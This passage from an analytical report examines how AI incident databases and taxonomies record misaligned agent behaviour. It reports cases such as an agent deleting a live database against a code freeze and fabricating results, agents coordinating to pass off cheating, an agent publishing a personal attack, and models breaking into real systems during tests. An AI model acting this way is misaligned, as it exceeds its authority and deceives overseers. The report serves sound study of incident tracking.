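The editors do not conclude that databases should give up on causes. Investigators in aviation and cybersecurity have similar gaps in their evidence and still look for causes. But this argument is weaker for misalignment than for most technical causes. The translation error was unambiguous, and experts knew a lot about how such errors arise. When an agent disobeys, it may not even be clear whether it made a mistake.

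A cause label can be accurate but too broad to help. Ezell and colleagues discuss two accidents involving the same type of vehicle, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as a collision with physical injury caused by "distribution shift", meaning conditions that differed from the training data. An engineer reading those records would not know which part of the software to fix.

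### Which records would settle the cause?

Ezell and colleagues propose investigating agent incidents by looking for three kinds of factors. *System factors* come from the agent's development and design, such as training feedback that rewarded the wrong thing. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as vague instructions or access to more tools than the job requires. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The word "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

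Applied to the accounting agent, the method gives an investigator something specific to look for:

| Possible explanation | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Poor capability | The agent lost the instruction during a long session, or confused two folders |
| Misaligned aims | The agent's reasoning mentioned the prohibition, and it deleted the folder anyway to finish the job |
| Loose permissions | The agent could delete customer records, although tidying the drive did not require it |
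| Bad instructions | The prohibition was ambiguous, or the agent never received it |

Some cognitive errors in the framework, such as selecting or prioritising goals incorrectly, come close to misalignment. But the framework groups that error under "decision-making" with forgetting or getting distracted from a goal. A database that used only the four broad types of cognitive error would therefore lose much of the distinction between an agent that overrode an instruction and one that forgot it.

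Investigators would need three kinds of information. Activity logs show what went into and came out of the model and the software around it. System documentation shows how the developers built the agent and what they changed recently. Tool records show what the agent could do and what it attempted. The model's written reasoning and its actions are especially useful because they can help identify all three kinds of factors. In one OpenAI evaluation, for example, an agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. An investigator who saw only the finished code might have concluded that the agent was just careless.

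Databases built on news reports have almost none of this information. Logs often contain personal or confidential data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted versions and that developers keep the full records for investigators. They also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident with the same model version and settings, which may require access to the company's systems.

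The records needed to establish a cause may be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The accounting firm discovered its loss after two days, in time to ask for the logs, but a journalist who heard about it three months later might find that nobody could still establish the cause.

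Even with complete logs, investigators may not be able to tell what caused an incident. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that models can learn to hide bad behaviour if developers penalise them for reasoning about it. An agent whose log never mentions the prohibition may have forgotten it, or may have learned not to write about breaking rules.

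Even developers with full access to a system's records can struggle to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause was not immediately obvious to OpenAI, which eventually suggested that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to produce the behaviour.

Still, the cause of an incident is much easier to identify with access to AI companies' non-public information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report in May 2026 based partly on such information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents fabricated results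 or tried to cover their tracks. Incompetence is a much less plausible explanation when an agent hides its actions than when it deletes a folder.

The Hugging Face case shows that outside investigators can find evidence of an incident's cause when they are given access. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated for days to get cheating accepted as success in a test. Such sustained effort is strong evidence against a simple lapse. METR now wants independent investigators to examine such cases routinely and establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active.

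So investigators can sometimes identify misalignment with reasonable confidence, but mostly where a company has opened its records. Counts of causes therefore depend partly on how many companies cooperate. If twice as many cooperated next year, the number of incidents with misalignment as a known cause could double, even if agents behaved no differently. If companies stopped cooperating, the number could fall to almost nothing.

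### One root cause or several?

Investigators who have all the records still have to decide what to call the cause. Ezell and colleagues draw on *human factors* methods, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. This challenges the idea of a single "root cause", because an investigator can usually follow the chain one step further back.

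In the accounting case, one investigator might stop at the agent's decision to delete the folder. Another might blame the permissions that allowed it, and a third the manager who let the agent delete files without approval. A fourth might go back to the agent's training, which may have taught it to value finishing jobs over following instructions. These accounts don't contradict each other, and removing any one cause might have saved the folder.

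If a database allowed only one root cause per incident, coders would probably choose the permissions. Anyone can check them in the settings, and the firm can fix them without help. Misaligned aims are hard to prove, and only the developer can do much about them. Coders could therefore classify many incidents involving disobedient agents as permissions errors. Each classification would be defensible, but the database would contain no sign of misalignment.

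Ezell and colleagues recognise that their categories overlap. A badly specified reward, for instance, can count as a system factor or a contextual one. They advise investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy. That is sensible for a company repairing its agent, but less so for a database used to track trends, because similar incidents could be classified differently whenever a new remedy became available.

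A database can record several causes and how certain each one is, as GMF already does. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a system with biased data whose developers cannot diagnose or fix the bias because the model is too opaque. An annotator can record both the bias and the lack of transparency. For the accounting agent, a GMF-style record could list excess permissions as a known cause and misaligned aims as a potential one. If the logs later became available, an editor could change "potential" to "known" or remove the label.

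This is much better than a single root cause, but GMF's two levels of certainty may not be enough. "Potential" means that a cause *probably* applies. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent knowingly overrode the prohibition. That possibility is well worth investigating, but it falls below the standard, so the annotator would leave misalignment out of the record. If such estimates were right, about 30 in every hundred of these incidents would involve misaligned behaviour, but the database would not record it for any of them.

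A third level, such as "cannot be ruled out", would cover these cases, but it would also cover nearly every other incident in which an agent did something unwanted. Its total would mostly reflect the number of agent incidents in the database. Annotators could give percentages instead, but they probably could not estimate them reliably from a news story. Their estimates might also rise simply because misalignment was in the news.

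GMF's text snippets may therefore be more useful than its cause labels. An annotator who attributes the missing folder to a generalization failure still has to attach a passage that supports that label. If the passage includes the firm's statement that it told the agent not to touch the folder, someone looking for ignored instructions can find the case later, even if the annotator was wrong about the cause.

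## How do tags work, and how do they fail?

The snippets that GMF annotators attach to their labels help people who already suspect a pattern and know what to search for. Tags make the same details countable. If coders have tagged every incident in which an agent ignored an instruction, anyone can plot the monthly total without reading the narratives.

Librarians faced a similar problem long before AI. A book can stand on only one shelf, so a librarian must choose whether to put a history of malaria treatment in India with medicine, history or India. In the 1930s the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed *faceted classification*, which describes a book on several independent dimensions, or *facets*. His facets came to include main subject, material, activity, place and time. The malaria book gets a value for each facet that applies, and a reader can find it through any of them.

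Facets also need far fewer labels than a single list. Four facets with ten values each require 40 labels but can describe 10,000 combinations. A single-label scheme would need a separate category for every combination someone might want to count.

The facets determine which questions coders answer, but somebody must also decide which answers they may give. With *open tags*, coders type whatever words they like. They can describe a new kind of event as soon as it happens, but one coder may write "rogue agent" where another writes "disobeyed". With a *controlled vocabulary*, coders choose from a list of defined terms, ideally one for each idea. These tags are easier to count, but a behaviour that isn't on the list won't appear in the totals.

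### Who and what: tags in the AI Incident Database

AIID's editors tag each incident in four fields: the alleged developer of the AI system, its alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems implicated. All four fields use the same list of names, so an entity's role is shown by the field it appears in. A company could be listed as the developer in one incident and as a harmed party in another.

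Atherton and McGregor ask editors to pair a specific tag with a broad one wherever the sources support both. For a robotaxi crash, the developer field might contain "Waymo LLC" and "Automated driving system developers", and the systems field might contain "Waymo Driver" and "Automated driving systems". The specific tags keep the record precise, and the broad ones let people compare incidents across companies. A broad tag has to describe the role somebody played in the incident, not just something generally true of them.

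The broad tags also help when a source omits a name. If a news story mentions only unidentified scammers, editors tag "scammers" instead of creating an "Unknown Actor". They are not allowed to guess the developer from a system's style or market share.

The October 2026 edition of the guide lists 37 preferred terms. Fourteen concern synthetic media, and they distinguish generated audio in general from the cloning of a particular voice. Other terms name kinds of system ("AI agent systems"), actors ("Information manipulation actors") and harmed interests ("Privacy"). None of the terms names misaligned behaviour. The only term for an activity, "AI-assisted information manipulation", describes campaigns that people run.

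For the accounting firm's missing folder, editors would tag the agent's developer, the firm, the customer and the product. They could add "AI agent systems", because the agent took consequential steps with real permissions. (Marketing a product as an "agent" isn't enough.) But they would enter the same tags if nobody had told the agent to leave the folder alone. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to describe what an agent used its authority to do, such as deleting files or sending messages, but in the narrative rather than the tags.

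The vocabulary can grow, and the October edition expanded the terms for agents and coding assistants. But behaviour tags would need a fifth field, because none of the four existing fields records what the system did.

### Separate fields in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* describes a catalogue built around that question. In September 2026 it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Its curator began with 602 candidates, merged the duplicates, and required every record to have a supporting source and a word-for-word quotation from it. Unlike AIID, the registry accepts research demonstrations and newly discovered vulnerabilities, but it keeps them apart from real harm by asking separate questions:

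| Question | Answers, with number of records |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent (380); a person, on the AI's output (36); someone else, with the AI as target (69); nobody, since the source only drew out a response (2) |
| How did the event surface? | An attack or attempt in real use (110); a failure without an adversary (92); a responsible disclosure (199); a research demonstration (86) |
| Did a real party suffer a consequence? | Yes (184); no (303) |

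Further fields cover the mechanism, including the type of system, what triggered the event and how independently the agent was working.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry classifies this as realised harm. It classifies EchoLeak, a flaw that made Microsoft's Copilot reveal confidential data, only as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. A scheme that called both "data incidents" would lose that difference.

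The 92 failures without an adversary are a natural place to look for misalignment, because no attacker triggered them. A real party suffered a consequence in 87 of them. But the group also includes physical machines whose control software failed, which can be excluded by combining fields. The system itself acted in 82 of the 92 cases, and in 38 of those it was generative AI. Real harm occurred in 34 of these 38 cases. Combining fields in this way lets someone count a category even if the registry's curators did not foresee it.

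The 38 cases still mix disobedience with incompetence, because no field records whether anyone had told the agent not to do what it did. The closest label is "Rogue Agents", one of ten that the registry borrows from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their authorised scope, but also agents that an adversary operates. A count of "Rogue Agents" alone could therefore include both a disobedient coding assistant and a criminal's hacking tool. Also filtering for events without an adversary could separate the two.

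If a source doesn't mention a guardrail, the registry's coders enter "unknown", which leaves open whether one existed. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources gave no information on how controls performed. The field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record, so nobody can use the registry to count agents with excess permissions.

A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the registry has no figure for agreement between independent coders. The "other" category for triggers is large, with 113 records. The curators disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, so one productive researcher could noticeably raise the annual total.

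### The Loss of Control Observatory

Both AIID and the registry admit an event first and tag it afterwards. The Loss of Control Observatory instead admits events based on behaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The Observatory also collects "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert.

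Their raw material is posts on X, where people share screenshots of what an AI system did or links to the conversation. They processed the posts in four steps:

1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, included an image or a chatbot link, and contained either a term linked to scheming, such as "disobey", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes".
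2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its prompt told it to keep doubtful ones, and 183,420 remained.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5.
4. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than any innocent one. The model must assume an ordinary error when in doubt and give 0 to any post without a transcript. A post in which the accounting firm only described its missing folder should therefore fail. It might pass if the firm attached screenshots of its instruction and the agent's false report, but client confidentiality would probably prevent that.

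Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to pass, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name.

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a measure that corrects for chance and gives more weight to larger disagreements. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed best with the experts' consensus, at 0.77. These figures are respectable, but the team had selected the posts to include examples of each behaviour alongside irrelevant material. Coders can agree well on such a mix and still disagree about whether a borderline post deserves a 4 or a 5, the decision that most affects the total. Claude models also appear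 in the posts, so the scorer was sometimes rating its own behaviour.

The number of incidents rose 4.9 times, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Posts that survived the first screening rose only 1.7 times, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3 times, so more talk about AI does not explain the increase. The same model scored all the posts, so a change of coder does not explain it either. But OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those five months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't know how many people were using agents. They accept that the rise could be due to wider use, better models, new reporting habits or a greater tendency of the AI to misbehave.

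The near-doubling of recorded incidents from June to July is weak evidence of a steady rise. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record. That may be true of calendar months, but July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day is about the same as the 10.0 a day in the 32 days to 12 March. If the Observatory's method hasn't changed, the rate fell by almost half by June and then recovered.

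The OECD's monitor lists the news of July's total as a single incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), although the entry covers more than 300 events.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that AIID had captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, but don't give a number. They say this is mainly because AIID relies on news stories, and journalists seldom cover technical mishaps that hurt nobody. AIID's entry test would exclude some of the other missing incidents. Both collections include OpenClaw's reported attempt to delete Summer Yue's emails, which produced 112 of the 895 posts.

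X overrepresents technology professionals, so the Observatory probably records more incidents involving coding agents than hospital software. Many companies forbid employees to post transcripts, and some screenshots may be fake. The evidence for some incidents also depends on a model's written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but cannot estimate by how much.

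### Which behaviours should have tags?

The Observatory already has a rough vocabulary of behaviour. To recognise duplicate posts, its software looked for types of action such as "delete data", "ignore instructions", "fabricate" and "bypass". Most of these terms describe something a user could see.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a more formal list. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would in theory signal a loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it is happening. Their seven indicators could serve as tags, but most of them would demand a lot from a coder:

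| Indicator | Meaning | What a coder would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | What the system's goals were, and that it hid them |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or situations | That the system targeted a vulnerability |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | A pattern of misleading statements |
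| Self-preserving behaviour | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Why the system acted |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining outside resources beyond authorised limits | What it obtained, and what the limits were |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation | What goal the system had learned |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | How the system behaved earlier |

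Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to confirm from an account of one event. Most of the others require knowledge of motives or a comparison with other events. The list also lacks a plain term for breaking an instruction. The accounting agent's false report might count towards deception, but the agent acquired no resources by deleting the folder. A coder would have to decide why the deletion happened before labelling it as goal misgeneralisation.

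OpenAI has a more suitable term, "acted without authorisation". *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company now tracks cases in which models did this, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. In one case OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. The term fits both that upload and the accounting agent's deletion, and a coder can check it against what the user had allowed.

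The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the list of indicators, also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. One sign of level 4 is that three or more indicators converge in a single case. A database that allows only one label per case cannot record this.

### Gaps, synonyms and drift

People rarely apply tags evenly across a database. AIID expects new incidents to have system tags where the evidence supports them, but an editor who corrects an old incident for another reason doesn't have to research missing tags. This is reasonable for a small team, but it means a chart of incidents tagged "AI agent systems" could rise partly because editors had started using the tag. Atherton and McGregor recommend filling such gaps through planned audits. Until an audit fills them, a chart should start on the date editors adopted the tag.

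A blank field can also mislead. AIID discourages "Unknown" tags because they clutter its counts of companies and people. This works well for names, but for a behaviour such as ignoring instructions, a blank could mean either that the agent obeyed its instructions or that the source didn't mention any. The registry's treatment of guardrails suggests a better approach, with three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "not stated". If the share of "not stated" fell from 80% to 40% in a year, fuller reporting could explain much of any rise in recorded cases of ignored instructions.

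The usual remedy for synonyms is to choose one preferred term and store the alternatives as aliases. AIID's software suggests pairs of similar names, but an editor has to decide whether they mean the same thing, because the ordinary interface can't undo a merge. Behaviours are harder to match than company names. If an AI deletes something it was forbidden to delete, the incident could be labelled "ignore instructions" at the Observatory, "acted without authorisation" at OpenAI and "Rogue Agents" in the registry. These terms overlap but aren't equivalent, so a shared vocabulary should keep the narrower ones and pair them with a broad tag, as AIID does with companies.

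Matching tags also don't prove that two reports describe the same event. The Observatory's software merged six separate cases in which Claude had deleted users' data, partly because they shared the same product and action. A later review separated them. It also split five posts about Replit into five incidents, although the team describes two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list. The first post also appears to describe the database deletion of July 2025, three months before the collection period began. These errors are small in a total of 698, but they show why a record needs the date of the event as well as its tags.

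A tag's meaning can change even if nobody changes the list of tags. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product may keep its name from 2022 to 2026 while the system behind it changes substantially. Merging duplicate tags can also change a company's incident count without any new incident. Researchers should therefore record the date of the data they used, and databases should keep dated versions of their definitions. When a database starts using a new model to code incidents, it should also use that model to recode a sample of old records, so that people can tell a change in coding from a change in events.

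The Observatory's threshold can drift in a less obvious way. A post scores 5 only if scheming is more plausible than an innocent explanation, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect some innocent explanations to become less plausible as models improve. The same forbidden deletion might therefore score 4 for a weak model and 5 for a strong one, so the total could rise even if agents disobeyed no more often. A tag for breaking an explicit instruction avoids this because its definition doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

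### Loaded words and expectant coders

The name of a tag affects how people understand the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define their 698 cases as "scheming-related", but a chart in the same paper calls them "misalignment incidents". The News International describes the Observatory's later cases as AI systems escaping users' control. A reader who saw only the word "scheming" would not expect the 698 cases to include a Google coding tool that misread a request to clear a cache and wiped a user's whole drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that limited capability may better explain some of the most harmful cases.

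Behaviour tags such as "acted against an explicit instruction", "continued after a stop command" and "reported work it had not done" avoid the problem because they leave the motive open. They also fit AIID's rule against speculating about intent.

However, these tags also cover agents that simply forgot an instruction, which the Observatory's threshold is meant to exclude. That threshold is better for a researcher who wants a short list of probable scheming, but a broader count with a stable definition is more useful for noticing a rise.

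Coders can still find what they are looking for when tags have neutral names. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique cited by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers in that field relied heavily on anecdotes and saw human abilities in ambiguous gestures. In its prompt, the Observatory tries to prevent this by telling its model to be conservative and listing common false alarms, such as jokes and ordinary errors. But the prompt begins by telling the model that it is an expert in identifying AI scheming.

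A database can test for this bias by giving coders a mix of suspicious and ordinary incidents without telling them which are which. A second coder should tag the incidents without seeing the first coder's tags, a safeguard the registry's review lacked. Coders also need tags for the opposite mistakes, such as stopping too early or deleting too little, because errors are evidence against simple incompetence only if they mostly go in one direction. The Observatory excludes ordinary errors, so its data can't be used for this comparison.

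## Where do misalignment incidents end up in today's databases?

Neither AIID nor the OECD's monitor has a field for actions an AI system took against its instructions, so any misaligned behaviour they record is filed under another label. The best place to look for it is the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the few schemes with a category for misalignment. Software has applied this taxonomy to the whole of AIID.

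### The MIT domain taxonomy

The taxonomy divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Some domains, such as "Misinformation" and "Discrimination and toxicity", describe harms. "Malicious actors and misuse" is defined by who was responsible. Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers what went wrong with the system. One incident can fit several of these domains, as when a scammer uses a faulty chatbot to spread false claims.

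Sidhu and colleagues call the taxonomy harm-oriented, but Mylius describes it as a list of types of risk and points out that it has no category for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property, so the tool Mylius built rates those harms separately. The gap also affects where misalignment incidents are filed, because the taxonomy has no harm category for a deleted database.

The AI Incident Database reproduces the definitions from an earlier version with 23 subdomains. Misaligned behaviour could plausibly fall under at least three of those in domain 7:

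- 7.1, *AI pursuing its own goals*, for short. The system acts against ethical standards or against what people want, especially its designers or users. The definition mentions goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.
- 7.2, *AI possessing dangerous capabilities*. The system has abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as deception or cyberattack. The harm could come from a criminal, a misaligned system or an ordinary fault.
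- 7.3, *lack of capability or robustness*. The system does not perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions.

The name of 7.1 implies that an AI is pursuing its own goals, but the definition requires little more than that it act against its user's goals. The accounting firm's agent did that when it deleted the customer's folder. It's not obvious that the agent had goals of its own, because the firm wanted the drive tidied and the agent was tidying it, but by a method the firm had forbidden.

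In some of the most serious misbehaviour of 2026, AI agents broke into real systems. They seemed intent on completing their tasks, or appearing to, and not on any broader goal, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. A coder who relied on the category's name could reasonably leave out all of these cases.

### What the tracker finds

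The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the taxonomy to AIID's records, which numbered 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Software from Arcola AI passes each incident's reports to a language model. In the 2025 version, the model had the full reports when it summarised them and chose the domain, subdomain and causal codes, all in one step, but not when it rated severity. The tool also stores a short justification for every choice.

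Each incident gets only one domain. The table compares the codes on AIID's website, which cover 988 incidents, with a fuller export of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026. The export figures come from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

| Domain | AIID's website | Tracker, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 567 |
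| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 243 |
| Misinformation | 109 | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 112 |
| The other two domains together | 40 | 66 |
| Total | 988 | 1,498 |

AIID's website gives totals for only the five most common subdomains. The largest is 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, with 253 incidents, or 97% of domain 7. The rest of the domain has eight incidents, so 7.1 and 7.2 together have at most eight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* page also puts the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 in 7.3. If the proportion was still 97% in June 2026, about 304 of the domain's 314 incidents were in 7.3 and about ten were in the other subdomains.

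The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of incidents in 7.3 fell between 2021 and 2025. This is poor evidence that AI became more reliable. Each incident has a single label, so a category's share falls when the other categories together grow faster. The initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 57% of the 2025 incidents to malicious actors. A rise in deepfake scams could lower the share of incidents in 7.3 even if agents were deleting more files than ever.

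Nobody has completed a systematic validation of these codes, according to the tracker's main page. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers.

Even a good result might not show how well the tool identifies incidents that belong in 7.1. The tool puts fewer than 1% of incidents there, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain one at most. Suppose the experts thought another five incidents in the sample belonged in 7.1 and the tool had put them all in 7.3. Agreement would fall by only five percentage points, but the tool would have missed nearly all the misalignment incidents. A useful validation would need many more incidents close to the boundary between the two categories than a random sample provides.

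### Four incidents

We cannot tell from the totals whether 7.3 contains misaligned behaviour, but individual incidents can show how it might end up there. The table covers three incidents in which an AI system may have been misaligned and, as a control, one in which hardly anyone would suspect misalignment. Italics mark likely codes, which we inferred from each scheme's definitions. The organisations named assigned the other codes.

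| Incident | MIT subdomain | MIT cause | OECD harm types | AIID lens | Behaviour tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional | Economic/property; reputational | *Failure* | *Ignored instruction; fabricated data; false report* |
| An agent publicly attacks a matplotlib maintainer (February 2026) | *7.1, or 4.3 (fraud, scams and targeted manipulation)* | *AI or human, intentional* | *Reputational* | *Failure or misuse* | *Published a personal attack* |
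| Claude models enter real systems during security tests (disclosed July to September 2026) | *7.1, 7.2 or 7.3* | *AI, intent unclear* | July record: human or fundamental rights; reputational. September record: economic/property; reputational | *Failure* | Unauthorised resource acquisition (IST); *continued after recognising a real target* |
| Lawyers file court cases invented by ChatGPT (2023) | 3.1, false or misleading information | AI, unintentional | *Human or fundamental rights; reputational* | *Failure* | *Fabricated citations* |

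#### Replit

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying it out. The system was under a code freeze, a ban on changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Although one of the incident's five reports is headlined with the claim that the tool "lies to cover its tracks", the software still classified the incident as lack of capability.

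That could be right, because the agent may have lost track of the freeze, and language models often invent data without any sign of a plan to deceive. But the incident would fit 7.3 just as well without the freeze, so someone counting the codes can't tell that the agent ignored a freeze.

AIID also suggests similar incidents on each page, but this would not help much in finding other disobedient agents. For the Replit incident, its text-comparison software suggests a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 and YouTube's mistaken ban of a chess channel. AIID's editors had to add a much closer match by hand, from the same month, when Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a series of commands.

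The summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes both the ignored instructions and the fabricated data. But the harm types listed are economic and reputational, and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident attributes it to "malfunction and misuse". It is unclear who misused the agent, since Lemkin had told it not to change anything.

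#### Matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh, quoted by Willison (2026), knew of no earlier case of this kind of "misaligned behavior" outside a test. The Loss of Control Observatory scored only this incident as high as 8.

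The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* has tags for the agent's software and the people it harmed, but displays no MIT codes. The right code depends on who decided on the attack, which is missing from the description. If the agent decided alone, 7.1 fits well. If its operator asked for the post, the incident belongs under malicious actors, where 4.3 includes targeted manipulation of people's behaviour. According to the description, nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. A cautious coder might avoid the question by coding the incident as toxic content or false information, which would put it outside domain 7.

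#### Claude

In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to IST, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open.

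The OECD's monitor has at least two records of these events. In July, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) classified the harm as reputational and as a violation of human or fundamental rights. In September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) replaced the rights violation with economic or property harm. Someone comparing harm types over time would see a change even though the events were the same.

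Both records also attribute the break-ins to misconfiguration, and the September one calls them a "malfunction". Misconfiguration explains why the models could reach the internet, but not what one of them did there. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in four runs after recognising that the target was probably real. A database that recorded only "misconfiguration" as the cause would group this with cases like a cloud folder accidentally left public.

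The label has some merit, though. Fixing the configuration is probably the quickest way to prevent a repeat, and a model whose instructions describe a simulation has some reason to treat everything it encounters as simulated. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be an actual attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged. IST wants to see the full prompts because they would help separate the model's behaviour from badly specified limits.

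Anthropic was more critical in a September alignment assessment, which AIID links to the incident. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. So "misconfiguration" and "misalignment" are both accurate, and a scheme that allows only one cause per incident would leave one out.

IST avoided this choice by classifying the behaviour. It recorded "unauthorised resource acquisition" for both the Claude incidents and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and placed them at level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5. A cause scheme might have separated them, because the OpenAI agents had escaped their restricted environment, whereas Claude's environment had an open connection.

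#### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and then cited nonexistent cases to the court. The case is Incident 541 in the AI Incident Database, where it has the code "false or misleading information". That seems right, because few people would attribute the error to an intent to mislead.

But the chatbot also clearly lacked capability, since it couldn't reliably tell real cases from invented ones. The incident isn't in 7.3 because misinformation has its own domain. The size of 7.3 is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems fail because they lack capability, since 7.3 leaves out failures that have a more specific harm category and may include failures unrelated to capability.

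The causal codes don't separate the cases either. The software classified both Replit and *Mata* as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment, even though the Replit agent broke an explicit ban and the chatbot in *Mata* had only been told to answer.

The OECD's software seems to give more weight to the lawyers' conduct. For a similar filing in Chicago, one explanation in the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) describes a "direct misuse of AI-generated content". "Misuse" makes more sense here than it did for Replit, because the lawyers should have checked the citations. But a user who counted records containing the word would group the lawyers' negligence with an AI agent's failure to follow instructions.

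### Failure, misuse and security

The slides on AIID from the NIST workshop suggest three lenses for looking at incidents. *Failure* covers unintentional harm from accidents and malfunctions, *misuse* covers intentional harm, and *security* covers events in which the AI system is the target. The lenses also reflect who needs the information. Companies, for instance, need to catalogue failures to improve their products, but according to the slides this is politically difficult because the same data bears on product liability.

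Misaligned behaviour has no lens of its own. An incident counts as a failure if no person wanted the harm, so Replit's agent is in the same group as the legal cases ChatGPT invented. The security lens fits the Claude incidents awkwardly because it assumes that somebody is attacking the AI, whereas in these incidents the AI attacked ordinary companies.

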